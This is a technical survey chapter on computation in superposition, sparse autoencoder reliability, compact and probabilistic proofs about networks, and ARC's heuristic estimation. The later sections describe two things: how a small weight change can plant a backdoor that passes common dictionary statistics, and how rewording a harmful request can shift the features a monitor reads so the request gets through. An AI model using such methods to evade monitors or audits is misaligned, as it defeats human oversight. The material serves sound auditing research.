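The constructions for computing with features in superposition use random weights, and a trained network might learn something quite different. Newgas (2025, *Compressed Computation*) trained small networks on the pairwise conjunction task from the previous section. A typical network had 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs, with three inputs active at a time. It had to output the conjunction of every pair of inputs. Each input had its own coordinate, so only the computation was in superposition.

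Hänni and colleagues' main construction connects each neuron to a small random subset of the inputs, but the trained networks connected every neuron to every input. Each neuron's weights took one of two values. In a typical solution, about three quarters of the weights were near 0.1 and the rest were near −0.25, with no visible pattern in which inputs got which value.

For any pair of inputs, this divides the neurons into four classes by their weights on the two inputs. If we ignore all other inputs, the outputs with a bias of 0.05 are as follows.

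| Active inputs | Both weights 0.1 | Weights differ, first is 0.1 | Weights differ, second is 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two classes that have equal weights, subtracting the two that have different weights and multiplying the result by 4 gives 1 if both inputs are active and 0 otherwise. Other active inputs disturb the individual neurons, but averaging over the many neurons in each class reduces the error.

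The trained networks learned something close to the other construction by Hänni and colleagues, which has random weights throughout and combines the neurons in the same way, but their weights take two values instead of a continuous range. The errors also grow in the same way, since Newgas estimates a variance of order k²/d for d neurons, which matches an error proportional to k/√d. Even with one neuron available for each pair, the trained networks spread every conjunction over all the neurons.

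The experiment is a weaker test of the sparse construction. At these sizes, that construction would connect each neuron to about 67% of the inputs, so it would hardly be sparse. The active inputs were also chosen at random, so there were no correlations between them for the network to learn. Results on correlated inputs could be quite different, as they were for feature directions.

The solution also depends on sparsity. With about ten or more of the 100 inputs active, some networks stopped computing conjunctions and output roughly 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs. In others, the first-layer weights stayed at their initial values and the network relied on the readout alone.

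### The true features are unknown

Tokens, classes and the inputs of toy models are convenient test cases because we know what the features are. The features inside a large language model are unknown, so researchers have to estimate them, usually with sparse autoencoders. If the estimated features violate an assumption, the network's actual features may violate it too, or the violation may come from errors in the estimate.

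Estimated features can vary with the random seed and the size of the autoencoder, so many researchers doubt that they correspond to anything definite in the network. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* suggests that variation with size is compatible with the existence of true features. If such features exist and are sparse, a small autoencoder should find the most common ones, and larger autoencoders should find those and more. The paper tests this on two large embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors, using autoencoders of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features found by autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features also appeared in every larger size. Between 26% and 59% of features matched across autoencoders trained on different collections of text.

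This is evidence that many estimated features are real, but it leaves a substantial share unexplained. The paper also proves that the dictionary is essentially the only efficient one if the data contain sufficiently varied examples of every combination of K features, where K is the largest number of features active at once. Real text does not contain every combination. If two features always occur together, no method can tell them apart using only the activations.

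An autoencoder can score well on standard tests without having learned the network's own feature directions. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. Such a dictionary would also pass a test for random overlaps, but only because its directions started out random. An autoencoder can also make overlaps look larger than they are by splitting one feature into several similar ones. The estimated dictionary then has a coherence close to 1 even if the network's own features hardly overlap.

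Small errors in a direction can matter more than the interference itself. An estimated direction that has a cosine of 0.9 with the true one consists of 0.9 times the true direction plus an error of length 0.44. In 4,096 dimensions with 32 active features, an error in a random direction adds only about 0.04 to a typical readout. But an autoencoder is more likely to mix up features that often occur together. If the error points along one of these features, it adds 0.44 whenever that feature is fully active, which is almost enough to cross a threshold of 1/2 by itself.

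## Using probabilistic bounds in proofs about a network

A proof about a trained network has to bound the combined effect of a very large number of small overlaps between feature directions, and accounting for each overlap individually takes a lot of computation. Treating either the inputs or the weights as random avoids the worst-case bound, but the two choices have very different drawbacks and support different claims.

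### Compact proofs

Running a network on every possible input proves exactly how accurate it is, but most networks have far too many possible inputs for this. A compact proof uses an understanding of how the network works to prove a bound on its accuracy with much less computation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jason Gross and colleagues tested this idea on a task called Max-of-K, in which a network reads K numbers and outputs the largest. Their main models read four numbers between 0 and 63. Each was a one-layer transformer with 32 dimensions and one attention head, which moves information between positions in the input. The researchers trained 151 such models from different random seeds and devised 102 strategies for proving a lower bound on accuracy.

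All the models solve the task in much the same way. The attention head weights a number about 3.4 times more for each step up in value and copies the numbers it attends to into the output, so the largest number usually dominates.

Each proof combines a general argument about models of this type with a calculation on the weights of one model. The calculation is much longer than the argument, so the number of arithmetic operations in it serves as the measure of proof length. The table shows four of the strategies, with accuracies averaged over the 151 models.

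| Strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 17 million inputs | 10¹⁴ | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 3 × 10⁷ | 95% |
| Avoid checking every combination of three numbers | 2 × 10⁶ | 70% |
| Also avoid multiplying out the attention matrices | 2 × 10⁶ | 32% |

The second strategy is four million times shorter than the first and loses only five percentage points. It works because attention takes a weighted average, so if a model is right on every input made up of the largest number, the last number and one other, it is also right on inputs that mix several of the others. The last two strategies need about the same number of operations for a model this small, but the last one saves more as models grow.

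### How small errors compound

The shorter proofs are weaker because they bound parts of the network separately. They keep the component of each part that the researchers understand and give the rest the values that would hurt accuracy most, even though those values may be impossible in combination. For example, a proof might assume the last number that is worst for one part and a different last number for another.

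When two parts depend on the same number, moving the average effect of the second part into the first before bounding what remains avoids some of this loss. This raised the accuracy proved by the third strategy from 35% to 70%. A bias that removes average interference helps in the same way, because only the variation around the average still needs a bound.

Errors without a pattern are harder to handle. The model's attention scores form a table, the product of four matrices. One pattern, that larger numbers get more attention, accounts for nearly all of the table, and the table's strongest component is about 620 times as large as the next. Replacing the table with this pattern causes only a small error. To avoid computing the whole table, Gross and colleagues also tried simplifying each of the four matrices separately and bounding how the errors could combine. The resulting error bound was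 orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound trivial.

Such a large gap can arise because errors with random signs mostly cancel. Suppose the error in each entry of the four matrices is +s or −s at random. Each entry in the product of the four error matrices is then a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms of size s⁴. In the worst case these terms add up to 32,768s⁴, but with random signs the typical total is only 181s⁴. Each further matrix multiplies the gap by √32, or about 6, if the width is 32, and by 64 if the width is 4,096.

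The errors in a trained network have fixed signs, so a proof can't simply use the smaller, probabilistic bound. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up, so they suggest guarantees for the typical case.

### Later proofs

Subsequent work has mostly reduced these errors by finding more structure. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59. Its output is a sum over 512 neurons, which a worst-case proof would bound term by term. But each neuron has an associated angle, and these angles are spread almost evenly around a circle. The sum is therefore close to an integral with a known value, and the gaps between the angles limit the difference between the sum and the integral. This gives a useful bound on the neurons' combined output without running the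 network on every pair of numbers.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small networks that learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects. The proof ran three times faster than checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Two earlier explanations of how such networks work gave no useful bound.

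Researchers had to write each of these proofs by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build a proof from a crosscoder, a dictionary of features learned from many layers at once. The proof follows the error from layer to layer. If εₗ is the error after layer l, then

εₗ ≤ Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + (new error in layer l)

where Kₗ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. These factors multiply, so if each is 2, twelve layers magnify an initial error 4,096 times.

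Much of the new error is interference. At each neuron, the proof keeps the feature with the largest contribution and counts the absolute values of all the other contributions as error. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the largest feature accounted for only 30% of the total size of the contributions on average. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised this share to 80% but increased reconstruction error by 20%. The method gives useful bounds for single layers of neurons but not yet for a whole model.

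Ignoring the signs greatly overestimates the total interference. If 31 other features shared the remaining 70% equally and had independent random signs, they would typically add up to only about 13%.

Proofs that cover every input in some range exist for trained transformers. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) presents an algorithm that can prove that a given text determines a model's output no matter what short text follows it. The paper tests the algorithm on a one-layer model.

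### The cost of a proof with random inputs

If the weights are fixed and the inputs follow a stated distribution, a probabilistic bound is an ordinary theorem about one network. But using it requires computing the quantities in the bound from the weights.

For a dictionary of m = 1,000,000 feature directions in d = 4,096 dimensions, computing the full Gram matrix takes m²d multiplications, or about 4 × 10¹⁵. Storing its 10¹² entries at four bytes each would take 4 terabytes, but one can compute the matrix in blocks and discard each block after use.

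The spectral norm is much cheaper. Its square is the largest eigenvalue of WWᵀ, which has only 4,096 rows and columns. Computing WWᵀ takes md² multiplications, or about 1.7 × 10¹³, and finding its eigenvalues adds little. (Faster iterative methods approach the norm from below, so they do not prove an upper limit by themselves.)

The table compares these amounts of computation with those needed for two kinds of sampling. One draws a random set of active features and computes all m readouts, which takes md multiplications. The other runs a language model with 7 billion parameters, which takes about 7 billion multiplications per token.

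| Calculation | Multiplications | Equivalent random feature sets | Equivalent tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 4,096 | 2,400 |
| Full Gram matrix | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 1,000,000 | 600,000 |

Both matrices are symmetric, so one can halve the computation for each. Even without this reduction, computing the full Gram matrix takes less than two minutes on a processor that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second. A model with dozens of layers may need a separate calculation for each layer, and a rigorous proof must also allow for rounding errors.

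The spectral norm alone is not enough to rule out many wrong readouts. With 20 active features on average and a nearly tight dictionary, it limits the variance of a typical readout's interference to about 0.005. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most about 2% of readouts are wrong by more than 1/2. With a million features, that could mean about 20,000 such errors on every input.

With the full Gram matrix, we can use the much stronger Chernoff bound. The next table gives this bound for a random dictionary of this size, assuming that features are active independently with value 1 and that a bias removes the average interference. A failure means at least one of the million readouts is wrong by 1/2 or more. The last column gives the number of random feature sets we would have to test without a failure to establish the same bound with 95% confidence.

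| Average number active | Failure probability, at most | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 10 | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 5 | 5 in 100 billion | 60 billion |

Computing the Gram matrix takes as much computation as running a million tests in every row. Sampling therefore needs far less computation than the proof to show that failures are uncommon, but far more to show that they are extremely rare.

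The comparison favours the proof in one respect. Both methods here assume independent features and a known dictionary, but an auditor can also run the network on real text, which requires neither assumption. The proof's small probabilities hold only under the assumed probabilistic model, and features that occur together can make large interference much more likely.

### Estimates that treat the weights as random

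If we treat the weights as random too, we can estimate interference with almost no computation. Its typical size is √(k/d), which depends only on the number of active features, k, and the number of dimensions, d. But this describes a typical dictionary, so for a particular one it is a heuristic estimate that may be accurate but doesn't prove a bound.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made the main case for using such estimates. These estimates rely on the presumption of independence, which means treating two quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the benefit with a detector that labels a model's output as catastrophic only when three conditions all hold. If each condition holds on one input in a million and the three are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Finding a catastrophe by sampling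 would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs, but about three million are enough to estimate the three separate probabilities.

ARC wants estimates that follow from a network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a simple argument gives an estimate of 0 for the average output, but the output is 1 on all of the first hundred inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. ARC's kind of estimator would change the estimate of 0 only by those hundred inputs' tiny contribution to the average, unless it also received an explanation of why the output is 1. This caution is useful if training might have produced a network that behaves well only when tested.

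ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that such estimators can always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation, if they are given a suitable short explanation of the network's structure. ARC hopes that they will do much better on highly structured networks.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for networks with random weights. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network made of plain layers of neurons. The method estimates a network's average output on normally distributed inputs from its weights, without running any inputs through it. It starts with the means and covariances of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them. More accurate versions also track higher-order statistics, which measure how far the activations depart from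 a normal distribution. For a network of fixed depth and large width n, the best version needs about n times less computation than sampling for the same accuracy, if the required error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions.

In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when they had four. With eight layers, the versions that tracked the most statistics did worse than sampling.

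The method also estimated the probabilities of rare events, some as low as 2 in a million, to within 30%, using as much computation as drawing about 5,700 samples. That many samples would usually include no event that rare.

Wu and colleagues calculate with the actual weights, but their guarantee on the error holds only on average over random weights. The error could still be large for a particular network, especially a trained one. When they used the method to train a small network to imitate another, it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the network stopped being random as it learned.

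### Networks that break the presumption

A single hidden connection can make a heuristic estimate badly wrong. If the three conditions in ARC's example all depend on the same rare property of the input, the probability of a catastrophe could be one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate.

An attacker could create such a connection on purpose. A backdoored network behaves normally except on inputs that contain a trigger chosen by the attacker, and creating the backdoor can require only a small change to the weights. Suppose a network has a million random feature directions in 4,096 dimensions. The attacker chooses 400 features that a text could easily activate together, then replaces the direction of some other feature i with the sum of those 400 directions, rescaled to length 1. Feature i now has an overlap of about 0.05 with each of the 400, so activating any 20 of them raises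 its readout by about 1, which makes it read as fully active when it is not.

Treating the weights as random predicts typical interference of 0.07 for 20 active features, about fourteen times too small here. Common summary statistics hardly change:

| Statistic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Largest overlap in the dictionary | about 0.11 | about 0.11 |
| Square of the spectral norm | about 276 | at most 1 higher |
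| Sum of squared overlaps for feature i | about 244 | about 245 |

Counting large overlaps would expose this particular change, because feature i now has roughly 900 overlaps above 0.05, compared with about 700 for an ordinary direction. But the auditor has to think of running that test, and an attacker who expects it can look for a change that passes it.

In the worst case, every efficient test of the weights may fall short. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* points out that most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way to rewrite a program so that its code reveals nothing beyond its input-output behaviour to any efficient observer. If someone could obfuscate a network's weights this way, studying them would be hopeless.

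To address this, ARC proposes following the network through training. The proposal assumes a *no-coincidence principle*: whenever a network behaves in a way that is extremely unlikely according to a good heuristic argument, there is a structural reason. Each structure could be recorded as it forms and given to the estimator. For the altered dictionary, the record would include the fact that the direction of feature i is a sum of 400 others, and the estimate could then account for it.

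This plan is at an early stage, and ARC acknowledges that it does not yet fully understand any nontrivial example of this kind. Wu and colleagues also list trained and adversarially chosen networks among their open problems. They propose dividing the weights into a structured part selected by training and a random part. Earlier measurements suggest that the structured part matters even without an attacker, because the overlaps in trained networks depend on the data.

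### Checking statistics of the weights

A middle option between a full calculation and a heuristic estimate is to measure a few properties of the actual weights and prove a bound for every dictionary with those properties. The proof uses only the measured properties, so the weights no longer need to be random. The theorem of Ivanitskiy and colleagues for random inputs has this form.

The choice of statistics greatly affects the bound. The next table compares four bounds for a random dictionary with a million features in 4,096 dimensions and a failure probability of about 1%. The first row gives the bound from the theorem just mentioned.

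| Measured properties | Method | Average number active allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence and spectral norm | Bernstein's inequality | none |
| Coherence | Counting active features | about 1 |
| Coherence and each feature's sum of squared overlaps | Bennett's inequality | about 1 |
| Two exponential sums for each feature | Chernoff bound | 20 |

The second row needs no inequality for sums. Four active features interfere by at most 4 × 0.11 = 0.44. If an average of one feature is active per input, five or more are active on about 0.4% of inputs.

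The exponential sums come directly from the Chernoff bound. For each feature i, one computes

Sᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ (e^(64aᵢⱼ) − 1 − 64aᵢⱼ)

where aᵢⱼ is the overlap of features i and j, and then computes the same sum with the sign of every overlap reversed. In a random dictionary, both sums are about 650,000. If neither sum exceeds this for any feature, the chance of any wrong readout is at most about 1% when each feature is active independently on one input in 50,000. A trained dictionary that passes the test has the same guarantee, however its directions arose.

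This approach saves little computation, because the exponential sums and the coherence both require every overlap. Statistics that need only WWᵀ take about 1/240 as much computation, but they cannot detect a few large overlaps. One could also calculate the sums for 1,000 features chosen at random. If all of them pass, one can be 95% confident that at least 99.7% of all features would, but this guarantee is only statistical, and an attacker could succeed by finding a single feature that fails.

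The altered dictionary comes close to passing the full test. The change raises the sum for feature i by only about 2%, so the guarantee is barely weaker. It should be barely weaker, because under the assumed distribution the chance that even ten of the 400 trigger features are active together is about 3 in 10²⁸. The bound is valid for random inputs, but anyone who can choose the input can still use the backdoor.

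The proof also needs a distribution of inputs, and nobody can write down the exact distribution of real text. ARC suggests learning this distribution from samples while still analysing the network through its structure. It reasons that training may have shaped the weights to look good to us, but natural data has not been shaped this way. This is reasonable for inputs from ordinary users, but not for those from attackers, who do shape their inputs.

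Extending the result from one layer to a whole network brings back the problem of dependence between layers. Measuring each layer's error separately does not show that the errors are independent.

### What a failure probability means for an auditor

Suppose a proof shows that a monitor misreads an input with probability at most δ = 10⁻⁶. If inputs follow the distribution assumed in the proof, a service that handles a billion requests a day will have at most 1,000 misread requests a day on average. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens when the monitor misreads a request.

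The proof bounds the monitor's failure rate over all inputs by δ, but the failures may be concentrated in one type of request. If a type makes up a fraction q of all inputs, the monitor could fail on up to δ/q of the requests of that type. When δ is one in a million, this limit is 1% for a type that makes up one in 10,000 requests and 100% for a type that makes up one in a million. An auditor worried about a rare type of input therefore needs δ to be much smaller than the frequency of that type, or a separate proof for it.

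A change in the input distribution similarly weakens the guarantee. If no input becomes more than c times as likely as before, the failure probability is at most cδ. An attacker who repeatedly sends one bad input can make it millions of times as likely, and the bound then no longer rules out constant failure.

When δ refers to random weights instead, it bounds the share of networks that fail, but the auditor has only one network. If a developer draws N random networks and chooses one to release, the chance that the released network is bad could be as high as Nδ. Training selects weights far more strongly than this, so δ alone gives the auditor no guarantee about a trained network.

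To protect against deliberately chosen inputs, an auditor needs a worst-case guarantee, at least over a limited set of inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends findings about a model's attention from a single input to every input in a region around it. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) proves limits on how far sparse autoencoders and related tools can depart from the network they describe when someone replaces words with synonyms.

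A small change in wording can change which features are most active, and this can mislead an auditor. In one example, a request about cultivating a pathogen activated features for pathogens. After a slight rewording, the most active features were for workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would have let the request through. In a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym could reduce the overlap between the sets of 20 most active features to 0.27 in the worst layer, where 1 means identical sets.

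Training the autoencoder with verification in mind reduced the proved limit on its error by about 90%. Even so, Ladner and Althoff could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that they would stay in the top 20. They attribute this partly to GPT-2, which changed its predicted next word after 21% of the single-word replacements. The experiments do not show how much of the instability comes from interference.

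An auditor concerned mainly with one feature, such as one that marks dangerous requests, can improve on these general bounds. Certifying that feature's readout requires only its own row of the Gram matrix, which takes about 4 billion multiplications to compute, and the bound doesn't have to cover errors in a million other readouts. With 20 active features on average in the random dictionary above, the chance of a wrong readout is then at most about one in 100 million. The auditor can also use the row to find the features that could distort the readout most, then write texts that activate several of them together to test whether the monitor still works.
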